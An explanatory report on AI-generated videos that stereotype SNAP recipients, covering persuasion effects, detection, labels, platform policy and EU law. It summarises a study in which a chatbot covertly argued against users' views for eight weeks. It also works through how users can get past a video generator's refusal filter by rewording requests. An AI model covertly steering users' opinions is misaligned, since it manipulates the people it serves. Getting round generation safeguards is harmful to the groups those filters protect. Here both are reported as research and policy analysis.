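A clip could plausibly shift opinion by 5 percentage points among people who watch it to the end. In experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, political advertisements increased agreement with their message by about 0.15 standard deviations compared with no message, or 7 to 8 percentage points on a question that divides people evenly. But opinions about a familiar programme are probably harder to change.

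### How the clips reached people

Ten percent of adults is about 27 million people. The TikTok post of the benefit-selling clip drew nearly 500,000 views, so reaching that many people would take about 54 posts of that size with no viewers in common. Several other clips drew millions of views, and news coverage added to the audience, so 10 percent is possible, but nobody has measured the actual share. View counts also include people abroad and repeat views.

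Money is one likely reason there were so many clips. TikTok and other platforms let users earn money from interactions, subject to each platform's rules. Rianna Walcott of the Black Communication and Technology Lab told Axios that this encourages "outrage farming", in which a video only has to attract viewers. That would explain why someone with no interest in food stamps might make a video about them. This is evidence of an incentive, but there are no published figures for what the makers of the SNAP clips earned, if anything.

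People also share clips they know are fake, as one user in the Axios article did, though a single case can't show how common this is. Critics who repost a clip to condemn it add to its audience.

News organisations and officials can spread the same message to people who would never have seen the original. Fox News did so when it reported some of the clips as real. Exactly a year later, on 31 October 2026, Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins posted a photograph of a Black man in front of stacks of money under the headline "SNAP FRAUDSTER". The post imitated the packaging of a Halloween costume, according to ABC News' *Trump administration's social media posts ahead of elections criticized for being inflammatory* (2026). The man appears to be an influencer arrested that month on charges of fraudulently obtaining more than $4 million in SNAP benefits.

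Rollins's post used a real case, so fact-checkers can't dismiss the man as an invention. But it still pairs a Black face with SNAP fraud, as the clips do, and it came from the official in charge of the programme. Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026) describes a realistic altered image on the White House's official account that falsely showed a civil rights lawyer crying after her arrest. Neither example involves the SNAP clips themselves.

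### Viewers who already agree

Recommendation systems and friends will often send a clip to people who already want SNAP cut. The clip can't win them over, so it may change opinion less among its actual viewers than it would in a representative sample.

For example, suppose 45 percent of the people in an experiment want welfare cuts before they see the clip, and 50 percent want them afterward. The clip has persuaded one in eleven of those who didn't already want them. If 80 percent of the clip's TikTok audience already want cuts, persuading one in eleven of the rest raises support for cuts in that audience by only 1.8 points, and the change in national opinion drops from 0.17 points to 0.06.

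### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

A recent field experiment shows how much an effect can shrink when people are free to do as they like. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. The experiment's subject was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

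After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against each participant's view of basic income whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end of the study, participants in one of these two groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

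That one conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 0.034. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts of 21 points and 1 point, respectively.

One reason is that basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's app. Even then, 40 percent never encountered the subject.

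But rarity explains only part of the gap. The covert instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. If those arguments had worked as well as the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations, five times the measured effect. The arguments were also weaker. Covert conversations contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

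An experiment that pays people to watch a SNAP clip guarantees their attention, as the open conversation does, so it would probably overstate the clip's effect in a feed.

The effect of video may shrink less than tenfold, however, because a video's message should be easier to get in front of people than a covert chatbot's. A chatbot can raise its message only when a suitable subject comes up, whereas TikTok can show a food stamp video to someone who opened the app to watch cooking. The SNAP clips can also state their message openly.

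In other ways the chatbot had the advantage. It argued against each person's existing view, while a feed often shows people what they already believe. It could also answer objections, whereas people can scroll past a clip after a second. The researchers chose basic income partly because few Americans have settled views on it. They expect smaller effects on more polarised issues, and SNAP is far more familiar to Americans than basic income.

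### Decay and repetition

The assumption that a third of the effect lasts is based on studies of persuasive AI conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 percent of the effect on British adults remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with 2,782 people after a median of ten months. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15 percent of its original size, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

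*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports an effect that faded faster. A five-minute chat with an AI about how Republicans think made Democrats 9.75 points warmer towards Republicans, but most of the gain disappeared within a week.

One third is therefore a reasonable guess for how much of the effect remains a month after viewing, but it is probably too high for a year. If only 15 percent lasts, the change in national opinion in the starting example is 0.07 points. A 15-second clip gives people less to think about than a conversation does, so its effect could fade faster, although a vivid character might be easier to remember than an argument.

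A feed can offset this decay by showing more clips. Suppose someone sees one a month, each clip lowers their support for SNAP by 5 points, and a third of the accumulated effect remains when they see the next. The total reduction just after each viewing rises from 5 points to 6.7 and then 7.2, but never exceeds 7.5. It shrinks to 2.5 points or less before each new clip, so monthly viewing sustains the effect more than it increases it.

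It is not clear that repetition works this well in practice. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes the effect of misinformation on political attitudes as fiercely disputed, but cites many studies in which repetition strongly influenced audiences, and long-term research that supports lasting effects. Velez and colleagues found that participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for persuasion later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further. However, the two groups averaged only 1.87 and 0.78 persuasive conversations per person, and someone who saw dozens of SNAP clips in a fortnight had much more exposure.

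### SNAP polls before and after the clips

Napolitan News Service offers the best comparison because it asked many of the same questions in May and November 2025. Its spending question mentioned the $100 billion annual cost both times, so that wording can't explain a change between the two polls.

| Voters' answers | Early 2023 | May 2025 | 10–11 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable view of food stamps | 63% | 67% | 64% |
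| Too many ineligible people getting food stamps is a bigger problem than eligible people going without | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| There is widespread abuse | no figure | 39% | 40% |
| Government spends too much on SNAP | no figure | 36% | 40% |
| Government spends too little on SNAP | no figure | 26% | 19% |
| People who can work should have to work or look for work | no figure | 73% | 67% |

Answers to two questions moved against SNAP by 7 points, more than chance would usually produce. But favourable views and belief in widespread abuse barely changed, even though clips about fraud should affect belief in abuse most directly. Support for work requirements fell, though one would expect it to rise if the clips had convinced people that recipients were idle. The available 2023 figures are close to those from November, so SNAP may have been unusually popular in May.

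Other polls mostly show stable or rising support. In mid-November, The Economist/YouGov (2025) found that 45 percent of adults wanted to increase spending on SNAP and 25 percent wanted to decrease it. By late May 2026, the figures were 51 and 20 percent (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). Coalition on Human Needs' *What the Public Really Thinks About Basic Needs Programs* (2026) reports that favourable views of SNAP rose from 72 percent in 2025 to 74 percent in March 2026. A group that supports these programmes paid for that poll, which matters more for the level of support than for the change. Investigate Midwest (2025) cites a poll from around the end of the shutdown in which 69 percent of Republicans had a favourable view of SNAP.

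The clearest decline is in support for higher SNAP benefits for single mothers, as measured in surveys by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. In April 2025, 68 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats wanted higher benefits (*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Oppose Cutting Medicaid*, 2025). In February 2026, the shares were 52 and 67 percent (*Bipartisan Majorities in the Battlegrounds Agree*, 2026).

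Most of the clips imply single mothers, so the drop in support for raising their benefits is relevant. But support for higher benefits for people living alone also fell, from 82 to 70 percent among Republicans and from 92 to 88 percent among Democrats. The drop for single mothers was only 4 or 5 points larger, a difference that could be due to chance. The two surveys were also ten months apart, and other events in that time could have changed opinion.

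Comparisons between differently worded polls are even less reliable. In February 2025, YouGov's *Government Spending* (2025) found that 62 percent of adults wanted more spending on "food assistance", but in July YouGov found that only 41 percent favoured more funding for SNAP.

### Other influences on the polls

Even a clear change in these polls would not show what the clips had done, because the shutdown could have changed opinion too. In YouGov (2025), 27 percent of Americans said the shutdown had affected them personally a great deal or somewhat. In a poll from the weekend after the Fox News story, published by Feeding America (2025), a network of food banks, 71 percent of respondents were worried about the government's ability to pay SNAP benefits. In *Government Shutdown Week 5*, Russell, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that people hurt by the shutdown overwhelmingly named the loss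 of food stamps. Someone who saw a clip that week had probably also heard about families going hungry, whereas participants in an experiment usually see one message and no reply to it.

The benefit cuts make answers to the spending questions harder to interpret. Pew Research Center cites an official estimate that the July 2025 law will reduce SNAP spending by $186.7 billion over ten years. A person who wants the same budget as before might have answered "about right" in June and "too little" after the cut. The share answering "too little" could therefore rise even if the clips had made people think less of recipients.

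Real fraud was also in the news, as the administration campaigned against it and prosecutors pursued large cases in Minnesota. In a Fox News poll in May 2026, 71 percent of voters thought welfare fraud was extremely or very common, and 45 percent thought it had increased over two years. Yet 56 percent said getting benefits to eligible people should come first, even if some fraud occurred. Navigator Research found that more Americans believed there was fraud in government contracts (64 percent) than in SNAP (53 percent). So even if the clips convinced people that fraud is common, many might still support the programme.

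None of these polls asked people whether they had seen the clips.

### Effects that an average would miss

The clips may have hardened the views of people who already wanted SNAP cut, but Economist/YouGov polls show no growth in strong opposition after the clips spread. The share of adults who wanted to decrease SNAP spending "a lot" was 13 percent in November 2025 and 11 percent the following May, while the share who wanted to increase it a lot grew from 23 to 32 percent. Because the clips had already spread by November, this comparison would not capture any hardening in October.

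Legislators might also misjudge what voters want. If 27 million people saw a clip and one in 2,000 of them contacted Congress, members would receive 13,500 messages, or about 25 each. A busy office could mistake these for a change in public opinion, even if every sender had held the same view for years. The University of Maryland's February 2026 survey found that 70 percent of Republicans wanted higher benefits for people living alone, which readers would not guess from the comments under the clips. No study appears to have examined whether the clips influenced what legislators heard or did.

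Welfare recipients have the most to lose, and a clip can hurt them even if it persuades nobody. According to Axios, some viewers celebrated the pain of families losing their benefits. A Black mother who has seen those comments may expect the same contempt from people behind her in a checkout queue, and some eligible people might decide not to apply.

Enrolment figures can't show whether this happened, because the new work rules were also reducing the number of recipients. Researchers would have to ask recipients, for example, whether strangers had mentioned the videos to them or whether they had started shopping when the store was quiet.

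## Detecting generated clips, and whether labels and corrections help

Telling viewers that the women in the SNAP clips do not exist might prevent some of this harm, but someone first has to identify the clips as AI-generated. People can judge a clip by watching it, run detection software on it, or look for a mark or record that the generator left. Each method works less well once a clip has passed through several platforms.

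### What viewers can tell

Viewers can only guess whether a clip is generated, based on the picture, the sound and how plausible the scene seems. Four recent experiments measured how good these guesses are. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) showed 87 people 18 real and 18 generated clips. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had 20 reviewers judge videos of wars, disasters and other emergencies. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 Americans on everyday scenes from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 clips to 212 students and 13 AI specialists.

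| Experiment | Generated clips recognised | Real clips recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 43% of those made from text, 79% of those made from a picture | 64% |
| Liang and colleagues | 60.3% | 71.9% |
| Xue and colleagues | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | 44.5% | 66.9% |

Someone flipping a coin would get 50 percent in each column. How often people recognise generated clips depends heavily on which model made them. Liang and colleagues' reviewers recognised 75.8 percent of the clips from OmniWeaving but only 40.7 percent of those from Seedance 2.0. Expertise did not help in Liu and colleagues' test, where the specialists were right 52 percent of the time and the students 55 percent.

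Liu and colleagues compressed their videos the way social media platforms do, which hides small flaws. They also cropped nearly a third of their full collection, because the most visible mistakes in a generated video may be in the background near its edges. People who see a SNAP clip after several reposts similarly have fewer visible flaws to judge it by.

None of these experiments used a person talking about benefits, and Xue and colleagues removed the sound. A voice could reveal a fake, but perhaps not to everyone. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) gave the same generated woman either a British or an Indian accent. UK participants thought the Indian-accented version was less likely to be fake. The researchers suggest that people notice flaws more easily in an accent they know well. If so, white viewers who seldom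 hear Black Americans speak might miss flaws in a SNAP clip that Black viewers would catch, but nobody has tested this.

### Confidence and sharing

Xue and colleagues also studied whether people know how well they can tell real videos from generated ones. Each participant watched nine of each, rated their confidence in every judgement, and said how likely they would be to share the video with family or friends. On average, their predicted and actual scores were both about 62 percent. But they thought they were better than most people, placing themselves about 13 percentile points too high.

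The kind of overconfidence most consistently linked to sharing was excess certainty about individual videos:

excess certainty = average stated confidence − percentage of judgements that were correct

Someone who is 80 percent confident on average but right 60 percent of the time is overconfident by 20 points. People who were more overconfident by one standard deviation (about 20 points) rated their willingness to share videos 0.33 points higher, on average, on a seven-point scale. People were also more willing to share a video the more certain they were that it was real, and less willing the more certain they were that it was AI-generated.

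On this evidence, people who are sure that a SNAP clip is real are the most likely to pass it on. But the study shows only a correlation, and some people may give high ratings to every question. Luck also affects the measure. If everyone had the same skill, scores on 18 videos would still have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the actual figure was 13.7. The lowest-scoring quarter of participants expected to get 59 percent right and got 45 percent. Many of them were probably unlucky as well as overconfident.

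The study also can't explain why some people share clips they know are fake.

### Detection software

A detector scores how likely a video is to be AI-generated, and whoever runs it flags videos that score above a chosen cut-off. Some detectors look for faint patterns that generators leave in the pixels, while others look for unnatural changes between frames. A newer type uses an AI model to describe what is happening in the scene and judge whether it makes sense.

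Liu and colleagues tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos, each compressed one to 20 times to imitate reposting on platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and X. With each detector set to wrongly flag 1 percent of real videos, the best one, WaveRep, caught 14.1 percent of the fakes, and only one other caught more than 4 percent.

WaveRep fails because compression discards fine detail, including the patterns WaveRep needs. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real video, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. WaveRep's AUC fell from 0.93 before compression to close to 0.5 after five rounds of it.

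A detector called D3 uses changes between frames, and reposting barely affected its performance. But its AUC was only about 0.69, and at its standard cut-off it flagged 44 percent of real videos as generated. It wrongly flagged even more when real footage had common camera faults, such as a lens hunting for focus. This is a serious weakness because the tool would have to work on videos people film on their phones.

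Liang and colleagues found an even steeper drop when they simulated reposting by compressing videos, halving the resolution, cutting the frame rate to eight frames per second and adding a fake news badge. The average share of fakes caught across five detector set-ups built on AI models fell from 46.0 to 1.4 percent. Most reposts don't reduce the frame rate that far, so detectors would probably catch more than 1.4 percent of reposted fakes in practice. The badge is more realistic, since the Atlanta clip imitated a local news station.

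The fakes in both tests mostly started from real footage, whereas the makers of the SNAP clips probably typed a request. When Liang and colleagues compared the two methods using one generator, the same five set-ups caught 70.5 percent of the videos made from text and 42.7 percent of those made from a real first frame. But seven detectors of older types did worse on average on the videos made from text, although two did slightly better. SNAP clips may therefore not be easier to catch.

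Platforms may have private detectors that work better than these published ones. Platforms can also check an original upload before anyone has reposted it, though this does not help with copies from another platform.

### When generated clips are rare

Even a very good detector can produce mostly false alarms if it checks mostly real videos. The proportion of its flags that are correct is:

correct flags = (*p* × *t*) ÷ (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

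Here *p* is the share of videos that are generated, *t* is the share of generated videos the detector catches, and *f* is the share of real videos it wrongly flags.

Suppose a platform checks 100,000 videos, of which 1,000 are generated. A detector that catches 95 percent of generated videos and wrongly flags 1 percent of real ones will flag 950 generated videos and 990 real ones. More than half of the flagged videos are therefore real, even though the detector misclassifies only about 1 percent of all the videos.

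The table compares this detector with one that performs about as well as WaveRep did on reposted videos. Both wrongly flag 1 percent of real videos.

| Generated videos in 100,000 | Share of fakes caught | Generated videos flagged | Real videos flagged | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 950 | 990 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 140 | 990 | 88% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 19,000 | 800 | 4% |
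| 20,000 | 14% | 2,800 | 800 | 22% |

A detector is therefore much more useful on a group of videos that already contains many fakes. Nobody has published what share of SNAP videos in late October 2025 were AI-generated, but it was probably far higher than the share among all videos. A platform could have run its detector on popular videos about food stamps and had a person review the ones it flagged. Automatically labelling every flagged video across the platform would have falsely marked many videos of real people as AI-generated.

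### Watermarks and provenance data

A company that runs a video generator can remove much of the guesswork in detection by marking each video as the generator makes it. Viewers can see a visible watermark, such as a logo, without special software, but they may overlook it on a small screen, and cropping can remove it.

A hidden watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern of tiny changes to the picture or sound that matching software can read. False alarms can be extremely rare. For example, a mark might consist of 40 yes-or-no values, with the software reporting a match if at least 36 are correct. If each value in an unmarked video has a 50 percent chance of being correct by luck, a false match happens about once in 11 million videos. But heavy compression can scramble so many values that the software no longer detects the mark.

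Provenance data is a record attached to a video file. Under C2PA, an industry standard, the record can name the tool that made the video and list later edits. A digital signature lets software check whether anyone has altered the video or the record since it was signed. This gives much more information than a detector's score. But platforms usually make a new, compressed file from each upload, and the record may not carry over to it.

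Finding a valid mark is strong evidence that a clip is generated, but finding none is weak evidence that it is real. For example, suppose half the clips in a feed are generated, 60 percent of those still have a readable mark, and no real clips have one. An unmarked clip then has a 29 percent chance of being generated (0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5)). Marks also can't identify clips from generators that don't add them.

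The label on the Atlanta clip was less durable than any of these marks because it was part of the original TikTok post, and copies of the video did not include it.

Liu and colleagues argue that marks will become more important as generators improve, because a detector cannot identify a generated video that matches real footage in every measurable way.

### Warnings before a video

Reliably identifying fake clips would help only if people respond differently when they know a clip is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants.

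In the first two experiments, Americans watched a one-minute video in which John Carter, an invented local official, seemed to admit taking a bribe. One version showed an actor, and another was a deepfake with a different actor's face. In a control version, noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words. Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

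The second experiment also varied the warning shown before the video. One was a general warning that deepfakes exist, and the other was a specific warning that the video had "been identified and flagged as a deepfake". Some people saw the specific warning before the real video, where it was false.

| Warning | Average guilt rating after the deepfake | Average guilt rating after the real video |
|---|---|---|
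| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group's average rating was −0.29. Compared with that group, the deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning. The warning therefore removed about 63 percent of the deepfake's influence, though this percentage is rough because each group had only 34 to 48 people.

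The video still influenced people who believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the specific warning agreed that the video was a deepfake. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, the same as for all 75, compared with −0.40 in the control group.

The third experiment used a fully AI-generated video of an invented vegan influencer confessing that someone had seen her eating meat. The proportion of British participants who relied on the video to conclude that she had eaten meat fell from 87.5 percent without a warning to 56.0 percent with one.

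The main problem with these experiments is that the people and events were fictional. Someone who reads about an invented official and then watches him confess may treat the video as showing what happened in the story, even if it is a deepfake within that story. Similarly, people watching a film don't decide that a murderer is innocent because an actor plays him. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out this interpretation, although nothing in participants' written explanations suggested it. An experiment about SNAP recipients, who are real people, would be less open to this objection.

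Spearing and colleagues got a similar result from two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Participants read about an invented hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a generated podcast guest name a local politician as the driver. Viewers who had read a specific warning thought the politician was less likely to be guilty than unwarned viewers did, but more likely than people who saw no video did.

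In the second experiment, the researchers also introduced the guest as either a respected doctor or a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the bad reputation together reduced the video's influence by only about half, compared with an unwarned audience that heard she was a doctor. These results share the problem of the fictional story, but they are closer to the SNAP clips in one way, because participants were judging somebody who was not in the video.

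The warnings in this study also appeared alone on screen for at least five seconds, so they were much harder to miss than a small label under a TikTok video.

In other research, labels have worked to different degrees. Clark and Lewandowsky cite a study in which AI labels reduced belief in online content but barely changed how likely people said they were to engage with it. Spearing and colleagues cite another in which a warning that AI makes mistakes, combined with a later correction, eliminated the influence of a misleading article. In the South African experiment on independence, an AI label did not significantly change how warmly viewers felt about the movement.

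### Fact-checks after a video

Two experiments on deepfakes of politicians led to different conclusions about fact-checks. The more pessimistic conclusion comes from *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). Hameleers and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times over a week in 2021, according to *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026).

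Participants watched either a genuine speech or a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the people who stormed the Capitol in January 2021, and the Dutch one showed the moderate politician Sybrand Buma attacking immigrants. Some participants then read a point-by-point fact-check. Others had read general advice on spotting false news before watching.

People found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but still thought worse of the politicians afterwards, especially those who had supported them. The fact-check made people believe the deepfake even less, but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The general advice had almost no effect. Most of the damage faded by the end of the week, though watching the deepfake twice made the damage worse among Americans.

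Correction worked much better in Dan's (2025) *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, a study with 2,085 participants. Fake videos suggesting a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice damaged an innocent politician's reputation and reduced participants' stated intention to vote for him. A journalist's fact-check greatly reduced this damage and in some cases eliminated it.

The difference may come from what viewers believed before they read the fact-check. A scandal video makes a factual accusation, so people who believe it have good reason to think better of the politician once they learn it is false. Most viewers of the Pelosi and Buma videos already doubted them, so a fact-check had little to correct. Their lower opinion of the politician must have come from something other than believing the video, perhaps an unpleasant association that remained after they had rejected what it said. This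 explanation fits both results, but neither study tested it.

If it is right, a fact-check could help counter the Atlanta clip, since nearly two-thirds of the commenters in the Times analysis responded as if the clip were real.

### Why a label may not change views on SNAP

The studies above measured beliefs about a specific person or event. Viewers who see an AI label on a SNAP clip can accept that the woman in it did not sell her benefits and still think that many real recipients do. They may see her as an illustration, like a character in a political cartoon. The Axios user who shared a clip after identifying it as fake seems to have reasoned this way.

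Racial priming does not require viewers to believe the clip. In the experiment with the fictitious Bush advertisement, pictures of Black people increased the influence of racial resentment, though viewers did not have to believe anything about the people shown. A generated face could plausibly have the same effect even if it were labeled as AI-generated. An AI label does not mention race, so it would not give viewers the kind of warning that is needed under Mendelberg's theory.

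Both arguments are inferences. No published study appears to have added an AI label to a welfare clip and then measured support for welfare or the influence of racial attitudes.

The closest evidence comes from a two-wave experiment with 788 people that Marquart describes. An accusation that a genuine video was misinformation or disinformation made people find the video less credible, but did not change their preferences on the policy it discussed. This suggests that people can lose trust in a video without changing their views on the policy. The support is weak, however, because the video may not have changed anyone's preferences in the first place, in which case there was no change for the accusation to reverse.

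Suppose a SNAP clip lowers support by 5 points, 3 because viewers believe the woman is real and 2 through priming and judgements about who deserves help. If a label removes 63 percent of the first effect, as the specific warning did in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, and none of the second, the clip still lowers support by 3.1 points. If only one viewer in five sees the label, the average drop is 4.6 points. With these invented numbers, getting the label onto every copy would reduce the drop more than improving its wording.

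A correction might do more if it addressed how typical the woman in the clip is of recipients, for example by explaining how rarely investigators establish that a recipient committed fraud. In an earlier experiment, accurate figures on recipients' race corrected people's beliefs for at least a month, though correcting beliefs does not always raise average support for welfare. Spearing and colleagues suggest testing warnings that explain why someone might have made a deepfake. Such a test could easily include a note that the maker of a SNAP clip may earn money from angry viewers.

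The whole argument would look much stronger if an experiment found that the unlabelled clip changed how much viewers wanted the government to spend on SNAP, and that adding a label changed whether they thought the woman was real but not how much spending they wanted.

### Doubt about real videos

Warnings can also make people distrust genuine footage. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the real confession video raised the guilt rating 2.47 points above the control group's when it had no warning, but only 1.58 points, about 36 percent less, when a warning falsely called it a deepfake.

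The general warning also weakened the real video's influence, reducing its average guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.49, even though it did not make people more likely to think the video was a deepfake. It seems to have made them less willing to rely on what they saw. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings about deepfakes altogether. This is reasonable because the specific warning reduced the deepfake's influence at least as much and gave people information about the video in question.

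Doubt can also spread to other material. In Spearing and colleagues' second experiment, people who had seen the warning gave less credence to the voiceover that introduced the podcast guest. In Marquart's experiment, the accusation against a genuine video still affected its credibility three days later. But some people assume that anything without a label is accurate, so a label on the original SNAP clip could make the unlabelled copies look more trustworthy.

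People with something to hide can exploit this confusion. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) report in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* that politicians can gain support by falsely claiming that a real scandal is fake, a benefit researchers call the "liar's dividend". These claims worked less well against video than against written reports, but that may have changed as generated video has become more convincing.

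SNAP recipients have much less power than politicians to answer a false accusation. A mother who filmed her empty fridge during the shutdown might have reached viewers who had just learned that videos of angry recipients were fake. Liang and colleagues' reviewers judged real footage to be generated 22.8 percent of the time, and they lacked the motive that someone who opposes food stamps has for wanting it to be fake. Fox's rewritten story treated at least one real woman this way, describing her joke about taxpayers as apparently AI-generated.

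## What platforms and the law can do

A company can stop or slow a generated clip when someone requests it, when someone uploads it, while a feed is recommending it, or when its maker starts to earn money from it. After that, a newsroom can still decline to run it. The earlier a company acts, the more views it can prevent. The benefit-selling clip drew over 1.7 million views, according to AfroTech, and fewer than a third of them came from the since-deleted TikTok post. Refusing the original request would have prevented all of them, but the company running the generator would have had to judge the request from little more than the user's prompt.

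### Requests for a video

OpenAI banned slurs and graphic violence on Sora, and Google's policy for Veo prohibits hate speech, incitement and misinformation, Axios reported. People made the clips anyway. Without typing an offensive word, someone can ask for a video of a Black woman at a checkout explaining that she sells her food stamps. The word "Black" also appears in harmless requests, such as one for a video of a Black nurse. The contempt comes from combining the character with an old stereotype, and a filter that looks for forbidden words will miss it.

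A rule against misinformation doesn't fit well either, because a scene about an invented woman is fiction until somebody presents it as real, which usually happens after the video is generated.

OpenAI acted much more decisively over disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., which users were making shortly before the Atlanta clip appeared. After his daughter Bernice King objected publicly, OpenAI paused all depictions of him at his estate's request. In a statement that AfroTech quotes, the company said it was strengthening its "guardrails for historical figures".

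A rule about likeness can protect King because he has a recognisable face, a name that a filter can look for, and an estate that can complain. The woman in the Atlanta clip has none of these, and the rule doesn't protect the real SNAP recipients she misrepresents, because nobody owns the likeness of a typical recipient. But the King decision shows that OpenAI could quickly block a whole category of video when the category was easy to define.

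"Demeaning videos of people on benefits" is a much harder category to filter. An AI model could assess the whole request or the finished video instead of single words, but it would still have to infer the user's intent. Users can also reword a refused request. Suppose a filter refuses 80 percent of hostile requests, and each rewording has the same independent chance of getting through. A user then has a 67 percent chance of getting a video within five tries (1 − 0.8⁵) and an 89 percent chance within ten. Someone who wanted the video for a harmless reason may give up after the first refusal.

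OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026 and scheduled developers' access to end on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora was using a lot of computing power. The racist clips do not seem to have been the reason. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* describes a plan to bring the tool back and notes that Google and xAI kept developing their own video tools in the meantime. As of December 2026, people can still make similar clips with other generators.

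### Uploads and recommendations

When the clips spread, TikTok, YouTube and Meta already required users to label realistic AI-generated video, and X had a rule against deceptive media that was likely to cause harm. OpenAI told Axios that Sora videos carried "visible, moving watermarks". Rules that rely on users to label their own videos mostly work when those users are honest, and people posted copies of the Atlanta clip without labels.

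Hate-speech rules can miss these videos at upload, just as they can at generation. The rules mainly cover attacks on people because of their race, and a video of one unpleasant woman doesn't openly attack anyone else. A moderator who sees a single clip may reasonably leave it up. The pattern is obvious only to someone who has seen twenty clips, nearly all with a Black woman in the same role.

Advertising rules can go further than rules for other uploads. *AI-generated ads raise fresh concerns over racist online content* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Google bans advertisements that promote harmful stereotypes and uses software and people to review advertisements before they appear. An AI-generated video that circulated on YouTube as an advertisement for a self-improvement app still contained racist imagery and mocked people's accents. Ramesh also describes a complaint by the game publisher Finji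 that TikTok had run racist and sexist AI-generated versions of its advertisements without its approval, though TikTok disputed parts of that account. These two cases can't show how often the rules fail, but they suggest that banning stereotypes is easier than enforcing the ban, even for advertisements, which platforms can check in advance and which make up a small part of what people upload.

Platforms can leave a video up but stop recommending it, which is milder than deleting it. A reviewer who is unsure about a popular clip could pause recommendations for a few hours while looking for the original post. If the video is genuine, its maker loses some time and perhaps part of the audience. That loss matters when the video is about a benefit due to stop on Saturday, but it is less harmful than wrongly deleting the video or labelling a real mother as fake.

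### Payments and news reports

Platforms can also refuse to pay for realistic generated videos that lack a label. This would discourage people who make clips about food stamps only because anger attracts viewers. It would not deter people who post out of conviction, and it might not deter some commercial makers either. For example, the account that posted the July 2025 clip may have been earning money outside TikTok, through the link in its caption.

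Newsrooms had the easiest decision. Any reporter could have checked the amounts in the best-known clip against the maximum benefit. For the videos in the Fox News story, a reporter could have asked each account for an interview. Failing to reach someone doesn't prove she is invented, but it is a good reason not to quote her as a witness. An interview would also have helped with the real woman whose joke about taxpayers someone had edited, because she could have explained it.

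### The European Union's labelling rules

Many of the clips of invented women would count as deepfakes under EU law. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers generated video that resembles "existing" people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interprets "existing" to include people who don't exist but plausibly could, and specifically mentions realistic AI-generated personas.

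Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 and gives separate duties to the companies that provide generators and to the people who use them, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains:

- Companies must put machine-readable marks in generated video. Those whose systems were already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start.
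- Anyone who uses a generator professionally must visibly label deepfakes, no later than when a viewer first sees them.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems and did not change the substance of these duties. The Act also covers companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU. American companies that add the same marks everywhere would therefore help American viewers too.

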